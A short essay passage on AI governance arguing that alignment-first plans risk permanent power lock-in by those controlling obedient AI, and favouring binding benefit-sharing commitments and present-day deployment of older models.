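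Forethought considers some kind of permanent lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Nothing like it has ever happened, so that estimate deserves little confidence. But the way it would happen is a serious problem for the plan to solve alignment first and distribute access afterwards. Lock-in requires AI that reliably obeys the people who control it, and solving alignment in this narrow sense would give them such AI. They would then be expected to share access just when they least need anyone else's cooperation. They could also delay sharing by claiming that alignment needs more work, since no agreed test shows when it is finished.

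Making binding promises about distribution before anyone solves alignment would be safer, even if much of the benefit comes later. Bostrom and colleagues note that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so most countries and companies have reason to agree that the winner will share its gains, as a kind of insurance. The winner would no longer have that reason once it had won. Forethought suggests adding clauses that require governments to reauthorise major treaties, to make it harder for an early arrangement to become permanent by default.

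Some AI can be distributed now, before researchers learn how to control systems that don't exist yet. Developers already sell models with the most dangerous abilities held back, and schools and clinics can use older models that millions of people have tried. A student who needs help with mathematics today gains nothing from waiting.
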